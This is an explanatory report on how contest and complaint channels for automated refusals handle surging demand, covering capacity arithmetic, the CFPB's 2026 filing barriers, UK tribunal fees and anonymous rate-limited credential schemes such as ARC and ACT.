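A new channel can increase the number of contests by making them easier to file. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 per cent, according to a study that Schmitz and colleagues cite. A third more contests would take Marta's agency to about 13,300, which is over its limit. Figures from online platforms may soon be out of date because contesting is becoming easier there too. On 30 November the European Commission gave Meta four months to make it simpler to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's reporting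 tool will be two clicks away instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

Demand can also grow quickly once people learn that a channel exists. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body to which users can take disputes with platforms under the Digital Services Act, received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Part of the growth came from accepting new kinds of dispute, such as those over suspended accounts, and user groups helped make March the busiest month. Almost half of the 24,000 disputes that year fell outside its remit or lacked necessary information, but somebody had to look at them to find that out.

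Decisions at Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. In the year to September 2026, the number of disputes reached 43,000 and the centre more than doubled its review team, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). It also cut the average time by two weeks, so a fast-growing channel can keep up if someone pays for the reviewers.

Platforms that report under the Digital Services Act reverse far more decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems over two years, and that the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that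 they reversed the original decision at least partly in 39.1 per cent of 45.3 million complaints.

That average covers figures from 9.6 per cent at YouTube to 93.5 per cent at the online shop SHEIN. The platforms now use a common template, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) presents as a way to make comparison easier. But Maynard warns that the platforms define a complaint differently. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes, so the average excludes those complaints.

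Even a single organisation can have two very different reversal rates for the same period. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions. In 72 per cent of them, the platform hadn't sent the disputed content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Users won 88 per cent of all cases, but 59 per cent of those in which a reviewer had seen the content. In reviewed cases about suspended accounts, the nearest equivalent to Anthropic's bans, users won 35 per cent of the time, but there were fewer than 150 such cases. Before Marta's agency compares its reversal rate with another body's, it should check which cases that body counted.

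### What a low reversal rate can mean

Anthropic overturned only 3.3 per cent of appealed bans in late 2025, but this doesn't mean that the other 96.7 per cent of appeals were spam. If fabricated contests never win, the reversal rate is the product of three shares: the share of contests that are genuine, the share of genuine contests in which the original decision was wrong, and the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects.

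Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 contests at Marta's agency succeed. Very different situations would produce that same 30 per cent:

| Contests that are genuine | Genuine contests about a wrong decision | Wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 100% | 30% |
| 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

In the first row there is no spam, and many honest people have misunderstood the rules. A clearer notice of refusal might help them. The second row describes an agency that needs a filter. In the third row, the software wrongly refused 3,000 people and reviewers upheld those refusals. A filter would not help these people.

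Accurate software also lowers the reversal rate. At Marta's agency, 10 per cent of refusals are wrong, so if everyone who was refused contested honestly and the reviewers made no mistakes, they would reverse 10 per cent. If only 1 per cent of refusals were wrong, they would reverse 1 per cent, even though no contest was fabricated.

Some low reversal rates probably reflect junk complaints. YouTube reversed its decision in less than a tenth of complaints. In the same half-year, according to Maynard, it imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", a large number compared with the 7 million complaints it received. But YouTube itself decided which complaints were unfounded, and a platform that rejects good complaints too readily would also have a low reversal rate and many suspensions.

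Anthropic's reversal rate on appeals more than tripled from one half-year to the next. The company may have banned more people by mistake, reviewed appeals more carefully or received fewer hopeless ones, and the published totals are consistent with any of these explanations.

The agency could estimate its share of wrong rejections by drawing 200 rejected contests at random each year and having someone outside the original team spend three hours checking each. This would take 600 hours, about 3 per cent of its capacity, and the estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

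### When growth uses up the capacity

Naito also works out how long an institution has before its load exceeds its capacity. Let *s* be the capacity divided by the present load, which for Marta's agency is 18,000 ÷ 15,000 = 1.2. If the load grows by a fraction *g* each year, after *t* years it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its present size. With a fixed number of reviewers, the capacity runs out when this reaches *s*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

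*t* = ln *s* ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

At 30 per cent growth, *t* = ln 1.2 ÷ ln 1.3 ≈ 0.69 years, or a little over eight months.

Load is the number of contests multiplied by the time each one takes, so it grows by about 30 per cent if there are 14 per cent more contests and each takes 14 per cent longer (1.14 × 1.14 ≈ 1.30). An agency that tracked only the number of contests would think it had about 17 months.

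The assumption of a fixed staff isn't especially gloomy. British public bodies are facing their longer and more numerous complaints without any extra budget, according to TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. If the agency does hire, and its capacity grows each year by a fraction *a* of what it has now, the capacity runs out when

(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s* × (1 + *at*)

This has to be solved by trial and error. For example, if the agency adds reviewers at a rate of one a year, it has 13 after twelve months, with 19,500 hours in total. By then it receives contests at a rate of 13,000 a year, which also need 19,500 hours. The extra reviewer has therefore delayed the point at which the workload reaches capacity by less than four months.

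| What the agency does | Time until the capacity runs out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months |
| Adds one reviewer a year | 12 months |
| Halves the growth rate to 15% | 16 months |
| Doubles its reviewers to 24 at once | 40 months |

Naito distinguishes adding capacity, which only delays overload, from slowing the growth of the load, and proposes a design that limits what enters review. If the load grows 30 per cent a year, doubling an institution's capacity delays overload by 2.6 years, whatever its size. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles the time left before overload. Marta's agency has only eight months left, so it would gain far more by doubling its staff. Halving the growth rate would help more only if an agency started with more than about 2.2 times the capacity it needed.

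The number of contests also can't keep growing by a steady percentage forever. Naito has in mind institutions that anyone can write to as often as they like, whereas decision receipts would limit contests to one per refusal, or 200,000 a year. At 30 per cent annual growth, it would take more than eleven years to reach that limit. The present 12 reviewers would have more contests than they could handle long before then, since 200,000 a year would require 200 reviewers.

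Real demand may also jump suddenly. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Marta's agency normally receives 833 contests a month and can review 1,000. One month at 2.7 times the normal level would bring 2,250 contests and leave 1,250 unreviewed. In each normal month after that, the agency could clear only 167 of the backlog, so it would need seven and a half months to catch up. People could wait far too long even if the agency's yearly average looked fine.

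Using Little's law, the agency can estimate the wait in months by dividing the number of contests in the queue by the number it completes in a month. If it completes 1,000 a month, a queue of 3,000 means a three-month wait. If the agency promises an answer within three months, it has to act before the queue reaches 3,000.

Suppose, finally, that phones come with an assistant that offers to draft a contest whenever a refusal arrives, and that 20 per cent of refused applicants accept. The agency would then receive 40,000 contests a year. Reviewing them would take 60,000 hours, which is the work of 40 reviewers, but the agency has 12 reviewers and 18,000 hours. By the end of the first year, 28,000 contests would be in the queue, and the last person to join would wait two years and four months.

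All 40,000 people in this example are honest, so a spam filter would have nothing to remove. The software makes only 20,000 wrong refusals a year, so at least half of these people were rightly refused, but the reviewers can't tell which ones without checking each case. Fixing the software would help more. If 8,000 of the contests came from wages counted twice, the agency could correct the fault, rerun those files and save up to 12,000 hours. The remaining work would still take at least 48,000 hours, far more than its reviewers could handle.

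## Fees, waiting periods and identity checks for everyone

An agency whose contests need 48,000 hours of review, but whose reviewers have only 18,000 hours, can hire more people, but it can make contesting harder much more quickly. Governments did this in 14 of the 84 cases of flooding that Schmitz and colleagues collected. A fee needs little more than a payment page, and an identity check may need only a text message. Both are forms of *friction*, which means any requirement that people spend money, time or effort to submit something.

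Marta would have to pay the fee or pass the check like everyone else, so much depends on who gives up on filing. Some evidence comes from a US complaint system that added waiting periods and identity checks in 2026, and from the UK's employment tribunals, which charged fees for four years.

### Complaints about credit reports in the United States

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, takes complaints about banks, lenders and the companies that compile credit reports. It forwards each complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to answer and decides for itself whether to correct anything. Most complaints concern the three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders' software relies on the bureaus' reports, so it can work as intended and still reject an applicant whose report lists another person's debt.

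According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), complaints rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Credit or consumer reporting accounted for 88 per cent of the 2025 total. The number of people who complained was smaller, because one form can produce complaints about up to four companies. If everyone who complained about a credit bureau had named all three, the 5.1 million complaints about the bureaus would have come from 1.7 million forms.

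The CFPB had little trouble passing complaints on to companies, sending 97 per cent of those it forwarded within a day. The companies had to investigate them, so they had good reason to want fewer. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers to handle disputes about 38 million entries. If each worked 1,500 hours a year, like Marta's reviewers, they had about 24 seconds per entry, unless software settled most of them. TransUnion has since added staff but won't give a number.

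### The barriers of 2026

In November 2025 the CFPB asked for comments on its complaint form. In reply, the credit bureaus' trade association asked for a prominent warning, two-factor authentication, and limits on how many complaints could come from one phone number or internet address, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*.

The CFPB added warnings to its consumer complaint portal on 4 February 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* explains that people must first dispute an error with the credit bureau. They may not complain to the CFPB until more than 45 days have passed, or while the dispute is still pending. A credit bureau has at most 45 days to investigate. People must also attest that they made the earlier dispute and that their information is true. The CFPB may ignore complaints that don't meet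 these conditions.

Cooley, a law firm, thought the notices applied only to complaints about credit reports. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) reports that the notices appeared before every kind of complaint, including mortgage complaints. It also quotes Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, who argues that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require people to go to the credit bureaus first.

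The identity check followed on 24 June, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026). People who create an online account now have to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. The CFPB also planned to validate postal addresses, and was considering a new category that would let companies return complaints from people who seemed to be abusing the process. It now counts complaints as backlog only if they have waited more than 30 days.

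According to Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026), the CFPB announced on 14 August that it would stop publishing consumers' accounts of their problems, which it had previously published with their consent. The CFPB argued that these accounts were unverified and one-sided and could mislead readers. It moved the old ones to an online reading room.

This last change doesn't stop anyone from complaining, but it makes the other changes harder to judge, because outsiders can no longer read new narratives to estimate how many are copies or to find a fault that many people share. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, Jacobs (2026) describes using the narratives for years to find such patterns.

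### How much of the surge was abuse

The CFPB blames the surge on credit repair firms that charge customers to challenge entries on their reports, influencers who urge their followers to complain, and AI tools that write the complaints. Some of this is *credit washing*, in which people dispute a debt they owe because the credit bureau removes it during the investigation, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*. In its annual report, the CFPB blames AI agents for helping "bad actors" flood the system, but the evidence it gives is that complaints rose as the use of AI agents grew.

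Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and another 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved. Together these make up 9 per cent of the complaints the CFPB forwarded. One credit bureau accounted for more than 90 per cent of the fraud returns, so more than 4,000 other companies suspected fraud in fewer than 47,000 cases between them. It seems more likely that the companies applied different standards than that fraudsters preferred that bureau. Companies also returned 302,200 duplicates, which the totals leave out.

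Consumer groups reply that the complaints reflect real errors. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objects that the CFPB offered no evidence of widespread abuse and never explained how it would tell abuse from a legitimate concern. The three credit bureaus' own reports give some support to the claim that the errors are real. They show that the bureaus closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a corrected report, in 2024, and 2.1 million in 2025.

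Those figures are also inconclusive. A credit bureau may delete an accurate debt because checking it would take too long, and the CFPB found that companies had defined this kind of relief differently. Relief also grew by only about 60 per cent while total complaints doubled.

ProPublica found that the credit bureau Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 per cent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. Equifax, which had just accepted a legally binding order to improve how it handled disputes, showed no similar decline. Many people complain about all three bureaus at once, so a sudden drop in the quality of complaints is unlikely to explain why two rates fell and the third didn't. TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented third-party complaints to an internal channel, and Experian says it investigates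 all legitimate complaints.

ProPublica interviewed Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit report listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed it twice with the credit bureaus and then went to the CFPB, the order the February notices now require. All three companies replied that the debt was hers. She tried again by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's manager confirming that she wasn't responsible. TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it didn't believe the request had come from her. She sued in January 2026.

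Sheppard's case shows that a filter against impostors can reject the real person. Such mistakes may not be rare, since the CFPB and a congressional subcommittee had earlier found that the credit bureaus' systems for detecting third parties were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns.

### Whom the wait and the phone check stop

A waiting period reduces the agency's work only if some problems go away in the meantime. If 1,000 people a month want to contest and each has to wait 45 days, the agency receives no contests for about six weeks and then 1,000 a month again. A firm that files in bulk can start earlier. Marta would go without her benefit for another month and a half.

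Requiring people to go to the company first can still make sense if the company corrects its own mistakes. But in 88 per cent of the credit reporting complaints of 2025, people said they had already gone to the company. Companies' records differ from what consumers say, and an informal attempt may not count as a dispute. Still, the rule may mostly repeat a step that people have already taken, and those who haven't taken it can falsely tick the box to say they have.

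The phone check makes it harder to invent people, but it does much less to stop credit repair firms, whose customers are real people who can read the code from their phones to the firm. It also gives the CFPB a phone number for everyone who opens an account. A decision receipt would limit Marta's agency to one contest per refusal without collecting phone numbers.

Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency and might be expected to welcome fewer complaints, thinks extra authentication will deter legitimate complaints and hardly reduce frivolous ones. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, he warns that a cap on complaints per phone number would force adults who share a phone to choose who gets help. A cap per internet address would affect libraries, shelters and legal aid offices. Joann Needleman, a lawyer for the financial industry, replies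 in the same article that real disputes are already getting lost among duplicates. Both objections could be right, though the caps were still proposals when they spoke.

### Complaint volumes after the February notices

*CFPB Consumer Complaint Volume*, a tally of the CFPB's public database by the commercial site American Default, gives monthly figures up to May. The last column is calculated from those figures.

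| Month in 2026 | Complaints | Complaints per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 541,194 | 17,458 |
| February | 496,920 | 17,747 |
| March | 614,671 | 19,828 |
| April | 629,075 | 20,969 |
| May | 662,917 | 21,384 |

February's total was 8 per cent lower than January's because the month is shorter, not because of the notices. The daily number rose slightly, and by May it was 22 per cent above January's. May's monthly total was the highest in the series. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *May 2026 Consumer Litigation Filings* (2026) counts far fewer complaints but also reports growth, of 34.8 per cent in the first five months compared with a year earlier.

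The notices may still have deterred some people, because complaints might have grown faster without them. The CFPB introduced them for everyone within a few days, which left no comparison group. The phone check came after these months. In November, News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026) reported that complaints were up and fewer people were getting relief.

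The CFPB was also planning staff cuts, and its latest proposal would shrink the team that handles complaints by 40 per cent from its size at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB?* (2026).

### Fees at the UK's employment tribunals

Employment tribunals hear disputes between workers and employers, such as those over unpaid wages, dismissal or discrimination. They were free until 29 July 2013, when the government began charging £390 for a simple claim that went to a hearing and £1,200 for most others, including unfair dismissal and discrimination. It wanted users to pay part of the cost, and also hoped the fees would encourage settlements and discourage weak claims.

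After employment tribunals began charging fees, claims fell by about two thirds and stayed low. The share of successful claims was also consistently lower than before, as the Supreme Court noted in its 2017 judgment in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor*. If the fees had mainly removed weak claims, that share should have risen.

A little arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that a claim is worth an amount *B*, the fee is *F*, and the worker thinks the chance of winning is *p*. A winner could usually expect the tribunal to order the employer to refund the fee, so the worker risks *F* only by losing. Claiming is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means that

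*p* > *F* ÷ (*B* + *F*)

To break even on a claim for £500 in unpaid wages with a fee of £390, the worker needs at least a 44 per cent chance of winning (390 ÷ 890). For a £30,000 dismissal claim with a fee of £1,200, a 4 per cent chance is enough. Fees therefore discourage a fairly good claim for £500 but not a nearly hopeless one for £30,000. Claims for small sums fell more sharply than others. The calculation also assumes that employers who lose pay what they owe, and many didn't.

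The fees may not explain the whole drop in success rates. From May 2014 workers had to contact Acas, a public conciliation service, before they could claim, and employers may have settled some of the strongest cases at that stage. But an employer could also refuse to settle until the worker had paid the fee, hoping the worker would give up.

On 26 July 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the fees had been unlawful from the start because they effectively prevented people from getting justice. The court considered what people could reasonably afford in practice, and found that some households on low or middle incomes could pay only by giving up ordinary spending they needed for an acceptable standard of living. The fees also made small claims pointless to bring, even for people who had the money. The court also found indirect discrimination, since the higher fee applied to discrimination claims.

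The court found that tribunals also benefit people who don't use them. Thousands of other workers can learn their rights from a ruling on one worker's contract, and employers have more reason to obey the law if workers can enforce it. Contests benefit other people in a similar way. If Marta proves that the software counted her wage twice, the agency learns about a fault that affects many other people, but a fee would make her pay to report it.

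The government stopped charging and refunded the fees, and claims rose again. The judgment doesn't make every fee unlawful. A €10 charge is far below £390, and the evidence from the tribunals is of little use for estimating how many people it would deter.

### Fees for information requests in Australia

Australia's government has more recently proposed fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated requests (Schmitz et al.). The bill it introduced in September 2025 allowed application fees, except for people requesting their own records, and ruled out anonymous requests.

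Under such rules, Marta could still get her own file for free, but she would have to give her name. A charity that wanted the error rates of the agency's software would have to pay. The charity's request may be more valuable, since the error rates could help everyone the software had refused.

A flat fee also does not limit the length of requests, and it gives people a reason to put all their questions into one. If a fee cut the number of requests by 30 per cent but each remaining one took 43 per cent longer to handle, the workload would stay the same (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). Schmitz and colleagues note that friction in general may not reduce the length of submissions or deter people who want to do harm. They class Australia's response among those that appear effective, but elsewhere describe the fees as only under consideration, so it is hard to treat this as evidence that the fees worked.

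### A test for any barrier

A fee, waiting period or identity check should raise the share of contests that are well founded. If it only reduces the total number, it has the same effect as discarding contests at random.

Suppose that *W* contests are well founded and *U* are not, and that a barrier lets through a fraction *a* of the first group and *b* of the second. The well-founded share is then

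*aW* ÷ (*aW* + *bU*)

This is higher than the original share, *W* ÷ (*W* + *U*), only if *a* is greater than *b*, meaning that the barrier deters people with bad cases more than people with good ones. The tribunal fees seem to have done the opposite.

Raising the share of contests that are well founded isn't enough to justify a barrier. Suppose Marta's agency receives 20,000 contests, of which 3,000 are well founded, and can review only 12,000 of them, chosen at random. The next table compares three hypothetical barriers.

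| Barrier | Well-founded contests filed | Unfounded contests filed | Well-founded share | Well-founded contests reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 17,000 | 15% | 1,800 |
| A | 1,200 | 10,200 | 11% | 1,200 |
| B | 1,500 | 5,100 | 23% | 1,500 |
| C | 2,700 | 8,500 | 24% | 2,700 |

All three barriers clear the queue, but only barrier C helps people like Marta. Barrier A fails the test, and although barrier B passes it, the agency reviews 300 fewer well-founded contests than it did when it was overwhelmed. An agency should therefore measure both the share and the number of wrongly refused people who get a correction.

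An agency could test whether a barrier stops well-founded contests by applying it to a random half of the people it refuses. Without the barrier, each half would produce about 1,500 successful contests in a normal year. If the barrier stopped one well-founded contest in eight, the half facing it would produce about 1,310. The agency would notice this gap of about 190, because chance alone would rarely cause one of more than about 100. The same reviewers should judge contests from both halves without knowing who faced the barrier, so that their mistakes affect both halves equally. An agency that already has a barrier could instead lift it for a random half, which would be fairer than imposing a new one.

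### Deposits, waivers and limits on paid filers

A refundable deposit could cost an attacker as much as a fee would, while costing an honest contester almost nothing. The agency would return the deposit, even to people who lost, unless the reviewer found that they had invented the case. Reviewers would need a strict definition of "invented", because otherwise the agency could keep the deposit of anyone it disbelieved, which would in effect charge those people a fee.

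Marta would still have to find the money in a month when the agency has refused her benefit, and a card payment would reveal her name. An ombudsman could keep her name from the agency by taking the payment and giving her a blindly signed token to send with the contest, but would still have to arrange the refund.

A deposit also doesn't have to apply to everyone. UK employment tribunals can order someone to pay a deposit of up to £1,000 to continue with an argument that has "little reasonable prospect of success", and must first ask what the person can afford. But somebody has to look at the case before asking for the money. If this took ten minutes for each of 10,000 contests, Marta's agency would spend 1,667 hours on it. The deposits would save time only if more than 1,111 people then withdrew. Ten minutes also may not be enough to recognise a well-written fabrication.

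The usual way to make fees fairer is to waive them for people on low incomes. The tribunals offered waivers, but the Supreme Court still found the fees unaffordable for too many people. Waivers also require proof of income, so people who can't pay have to hand over more personal data than people who can. The agency's records wrongly put Marta over the income limit, so if it used them to decide on the waiver, she would have to pay to contest the error. Letting people simply declare their income would avoid this, as would exempting benefits cases from fees altogether. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions already prohibit fees for welfare applications.

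If most of the load comes from firms that file for money, an agency can change what those firms earn without adding burdens for individuals. The Netherlands did this for objections to property valuations by stopping intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of request. Such a rule wouldn't affect a charity that files for 800 clients without charging them, but it could take away help from people who have no charity to turn to.

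A firm that charges for each contest it files profits even from hopeless ones, whereas a firm paid only for wins has a reason to turn those down. But a firm paid only for wins will choose cases it expects to win, and those are the well-founded ones only if the reviewers are accurate. A credit repair firm paid for each deleted debt, for example, would make a lot of money if a credit bureau deleted entries without checking them.

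The credit bureaus' trade association has proposed that organisations with a legitimate need to file many complaints should register. Registration could suit the charity, which could then send its 800 cases as a group. In return, the charity could keep proof of each client's consent and let the ombudsman check a sample. The ombudsman should run the register, because an agency that ran it could remove the organisations that challenged its decisions most often.

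## Limiting contests per person without knowing who the person is

Suppose Marta also applies for a warehouse job and never hears back. Software may have rejected her within a second, but the employer sent no notice or decision receipt, so she has nothing to show an ombudsman if she wants one to investigate. Other people have no receipt because they lost it or because the decision-maker refuses to issue any.

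An ombudsman who accepts contests from such people needs another way to stop one person from sending ten thousand. The usual advice is to tie the limit to a verified identity, which the CFPB partly did when it began verifying phone numbers. A passport check would let the ombudsman count each person's contests accurately, but it would also create a list of everyone who had complained about an employer.

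To enforce a limit of, say, three contests a year, the ombudsman only needs to know that a contest isn't the sender's fourth that year. Marta's phone can prove this without revealing her name.

### Checking identity once

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, separate the identity check from the counting. They wrote their draft for websites that want to admit automated programs up to a limit, and they warn that it has had little security analysis. Adapted to contests, the design would work like this:

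1. Marta shows her identity card at a post office, which puts a signed statement on her phone that it has checked a real person.
2. Her phone proves to the ombudsman, in zero knowledge, that it holds such a statement. It also sends a nullifier that is specific to her, this ombudsman and this year.
3. If nobody has enrolled with that nullifier before, the ombudsman gives her phone a credential for three contests.
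4. Marta uses the credential up to three times, and the ombudsman can't tell that the contests came from the same person.

The post office knows Marta's name but not whether she enrolled anywhere. The ombudsman knows that somebody enrolled, but not who. If they compared records, they would find no number in common, although the timing could still identify her if she enrolled five minutes after leaving the counter. She can use the same statement with other channels, and each would see a different nullifier.

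The proof in the second step takes far more computing than those in the fourth, so Rescorla and Barnes use it only once per period to spare websites from checking it with every request. At three contests a year, the extra computing would hardly matter. A contest channel could therefore drop the credential and have the phone make the second-step proof each time, with separate nullifiers for the first, second and third contest.

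### A credential that counts to three

For the fourth step, Rescorla and Barnes use Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a method from engineers at Apple and Cloudflare. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies how it works.

When Marta enrols, her phone picks a random secret and sends the ombudsman a commitment to it, which fixes the secret without revealing it. The ombudsman uses its private keys to turn the commitment into a credential and sends it back. The phone removes the masking that hid the secret, and now holds a credential for a secret the ombudsman has never seen.

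The phone also keeps a counter, which starts at 0. For each contest it computes a *tag*:

tag = *T* ÷ (*s* + *c*)

Here *s* is the secret, *c* is the counter, and *T* is a number that anyone can compute from a public label such as "contests 2026". After each contest, the phone adds one to the counter.

In a toy version, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 101. Let the secret be 37 and *T* be 5.

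- First contest: dividing by 37 means multiplying by 71, because 37 × 71 = 2,627 leaves 1. The tag is 5 × 71 = 355, which leaves 52.
- Second contest: dividing by 38 means multiplying by 8, so the tag is 40.
- Third contest: dividing by 39 means multiplying by 57. That gives 285, which leaves 83.

The ombudsman sees 52, 40 and 83, which look unrelated, and keeps them in a list. With each tag, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential, that it computed the tag from the secret in that credential, and that the counter is below three. For a fourth contest the counter would be 3, so the phone couldn't make the proof. If Marta set the counter back to 0, the tag would be 52 again, and the ombudsman would find it in the list.

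To prove that the counter is below the limit without revealing the counter, the phone splits it into digits. It commits to each digit and proves that each is 0 or 1. A limit of three uses two digits, each with a place value of 1, so their sum can only be 0, 1 or 2. The ombudsman then checks that the commitments to the digits add up to the commitment to the counter. Doubling the limit adds only one digit. With a limit of three, the tag and its proofs take up 615 bytes.

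The counter has to stay hidden because a value of 2 would reveal that the sender had already contested twice. If nearly everyone contests only once, very few people might fit that description. Yun and colleagues hide the counter, but the companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun et al., 2026), still includes it openly in the token.

A repeated tag shows that two contests came from the same credential, but not whose it was. A tag can repeat by accident, for example if Marta restores her phone from an old backup and the counter returns to an earlier number. The ombudsman should then let the phone try the next number instead of assuming fraud.

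The label determines what the limit covers. If it contains only the year, Marta can file three contests in total that year. If it also names the employer, she can file three against each employer. The ombudsman can raise the limit for everyone without issuing new credentials, because the phone and the server agree on the limit only when the phone uses the credential.

Checking a credential requires the private keys used to issue it, so ARC works only if the same organisation issues and accepts credentials. This is why the post office in the example signs a statement and the ombudsman issues the credential.

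### Two other ways to count

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) describes a scheme, ACT, that works more like a prepaid card. Marta starts with a token worth three credits. When she contests a decision, her phone reveals the token's nullifier and proves that at least one credit is left, without showing the balance. The ombudsman records the nullifier and signs a new token for the remaining two credits, without seeing the balance or the new nullifier.

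The ombudsman can also return some or all of the credits Marta has just spent. A channel could do this whenever a contest turns out to be well founded, so that someone with four wrong refusals in a year doesn't run out.

But the returned credits arrive in the same reply as the new token, and the old token becomes invalid as soon as the phone spends from it (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*). If the ombudsman waited three months for the reviewer's decision before replying, Marta couldn't file anything else until then. Three separate one-credit tokens would avoid this, because she could still use two while the third was pending.

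If a reply were lost, she would lose her remaining credits, so the ombudsman has to keep a copy for her phone to fetch. Schlesinger and Meunier allow servers to delete these copies after a while. For contests, the ombudsman should keep them for months, since people may rarely check their phones.

The ombudsman could also track people through the context value that every token carries. This value is visible when the phone spends from the token, and each new token inherits it. Schlesinger and Katz warn that if an issuer gave each person a different value, it could link everything that person did. Phones should therefore check that everyone receives the same value, such as "contests 2026".

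*Rate-limiting nullifiers*, which developers in the Ethereum community designed for anonymous messaging, expose people who exceed the limit. Each member registers a disguised version of a secret. For each permitted message, the member's phone calculates a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, and reveals one point on the line. The text of the message determines which point.

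Suppose Marta's secret is 37 and the line for her first contest has a slope of 8. The contest might reveal the point (4, 69). A line through that point could cross the vertical axis anywhere, so the ombudsman learns nothing about the secret. If Marta reuses the permission for a different contest, the ombudsman gets a second point, say (9, 109). The slope must be (109 − 69) ÷ (9 − 4) = 8, so the line crosses the vertical axis at 69 − 4 × 8 = 37, which is her secret.

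Anyone who has both points can find her entry in the register and recognise her earlier contests. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, as in the ARC example.

| | ARC | ACT | Rate-limiting nullifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the channel stores for each contest | A 33-byte tag | A 32-byte nullifier, and a copy of the reply for a while | A nullifier and one point, plus the register of members |
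| What overuse reveals | Two contests came from the same credential | Someone tried to spend the same token twice | The person's secret, and through it their register entry and earlier contests |
| How someone gets more contests | A new label gives everyone a fresh allowance | The channel returns spent credits, or issues a new token | A new period gives everyone a fresh allowance |

Storage is trivial in all three schemes, since 10,000 tags take up about 330 kilobytes. The penalty for overuse matters more. Exposing spammers may be acceptable in a chat network, but in a contest channel it could unmask an honest person whose phone was restored from a backup. ARC and ACT have milder penalties. Neither lets an ombudsman suspend somebody for what a contest contained, although an ombudsman using ACT could refuse to send a new token, and would need a good reason to do so.

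### Why the IETF stopped work on ARC

On 22 July 2026 the IETF's Privacy Pass working group abandoned ARC. Benjamin Schwartz wrote in the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026) that the group had been "unable to develop an attractive version of ARC with post-quantum unlinkability" and wanted to work on alternatives that could offer it. The draft expired on 3 September.

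*Post-quantum unlinkability* means that nobody can connect two uses of a credential even with a quantum computer. The toy example shows why ARC lacks it. Anyone who knows that *T* is 5 can divide it by each tag:

- 5 ÷ 52 gives 37.
- 5 ÷ 40 gives 38.
- 5 ÷ 83 gives 39.

The results are neighbours, so the three contests probably came from one phone. In the real system, the tags are points on an elliptic curve, where ordinary computers cannot do this division in any reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Real secrets have up to 78 digits, so two results that differed by only one or two would almost certainly belong to the same person. *Late binding with PQ privacy* (Patton, 2026) explained the attack to the working group in May.

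The attack links Marta's contests to each other but not to her enrolment, because her original commitment fits every possible secret equally well. However, if she gives her name in one contest, an attacker can identify her in the others. Suppose that in 2026 she wins her benefits case and gives the payment desk her name. She also contests the warehouse's rejection through the same ombudsman, loses, and doesn't give her name in that case. In 2036 someone with a copy of the tags could work out that both contests came from her.

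Patton expects suitable quantum computers perhaps as early as 2029. The risk starts earlier, since anyone who copies the tags today can keep them until such a machine exists. The ombudsman can delete each year's tags once the label expires, but this doesn't help if an intruder or a dishonest employee has already copied them. If phones enrolled with a new secret each year, an attacker could link only contests from the same year.

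One-use blind tokens, such as decision receipts, don't have this weakness. According to Patton, ACT avoids it too. When the ombudsman issues a token, the commitment could contain any nullifier, and each new token has a fresh one. Rate-limiting nullifiers normally hide the secret with hash functions, which no known quantum method can reverse efficiently.

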